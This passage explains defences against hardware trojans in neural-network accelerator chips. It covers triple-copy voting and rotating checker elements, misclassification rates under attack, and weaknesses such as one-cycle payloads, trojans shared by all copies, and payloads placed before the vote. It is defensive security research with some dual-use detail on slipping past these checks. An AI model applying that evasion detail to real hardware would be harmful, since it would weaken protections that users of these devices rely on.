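| Max pooling (keeps the largest of several values), centre of the image | 16% to 35% |
| ReLU6 (limits values to between 0 and 6) | 68% to 91% |
| Classification (picks the highest score) | 100% |

The low figures for multiplication depend on the payload, which only made a multiplier less precise. Clements and Lao caused wrong answers by changing about two chosen neurons, so these layers are not safe from every trojan.

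Sun and colleagues' selective hardware redundancy puts three copies of each vulnerable element on the chip and uses their majority vote as the result. This corrects a wrong value immediately and increases the design's area by 6% to 10%. Protecting every element this way increased the area by 99%, according to the paper, which is surprisingly little for three copies of everything.

Their other method combines hardware and time redundancy. Two checking elements each go through the working elements of the same type in turn, repeating one element's calculation in each clock cycle. If the results differ, a spare replaces the faulty element. This added 128 logic modules to every design, or about 0.3% of the area. A full round of checks takes 52 to 148 cycles, depending on the network. At 100 million cycles a second, 148 cycles take about 1.5 microseconds, so a spare would replace an element that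 is always wrong long before the CIFAR-10 accelerator finished an image.

Sun and colleagues then attacked each method at the most damaging place it left exposed. The networks misclassified 9% to 14% of images when protected by selective hardware redundancy and 5% to 14% when protected by the combined method. They misclassified 100% when the attacker could alter an unprotected classification element.

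The combined method is less reliable against a brief payload. In the largest design, the checkers test each ReLU6 element about once every 148 cycles. If the payload changes one value in one cycle and then stops, the chance of catching it is less than 1%. Three permanent copies would correct that value whenever the change occurred.

### When the copies share a trojan

Two clean copies will outvote a third whose payload produces a wrong value, whether a pin, a comparator or a counter triggered it. If an attacker can alter $f$ copies so that they agree on a wrong value, the vote needs at least $2f+1$ copies in total. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter one element, so three copies are enough.

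That assumption fails if the trojan was in the element's design before anyone copied it. Three copies with the same comparator receive the same data, so their triggers fire together and they output the same wrong value. Three identical counters also fire together if they start from the same reset, and a shared trigger wire activates every copy at once. The combined method is slightly better against triggers that count events in the data, because its checking elements process different data from the working elements and may reach a different count. Copies from independent suppliers are less likely to contain the same trojan, but they must produce exactly the same numbers for the vote to work.

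Redundancy also cannot correct values that were wrong before they reached the copies. In the cat-and-horse example, the multiplexers swap the scores before the classification element reads them, so three clean copies of that element would all pick horse. Selective hardware redundancy fails too if the payload comes after the vote or in the voting circuit itself. Sun and colleagues argue that the combined method can survive an attack on its voting circuit alone, because the spares it switches in still calculate correctly. They acknowledge that neither method does much against a trojan that leaks data without changing results.

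Rechecking some images in trusted software tests the whole path from the input to the logits, including the multiplexers. If a device rechecks a randomly chosen 1% of its images, it takes about 100 images on average to catch a payload that stays active. A payload that acts on a single image has a 99% chance of going undetected.
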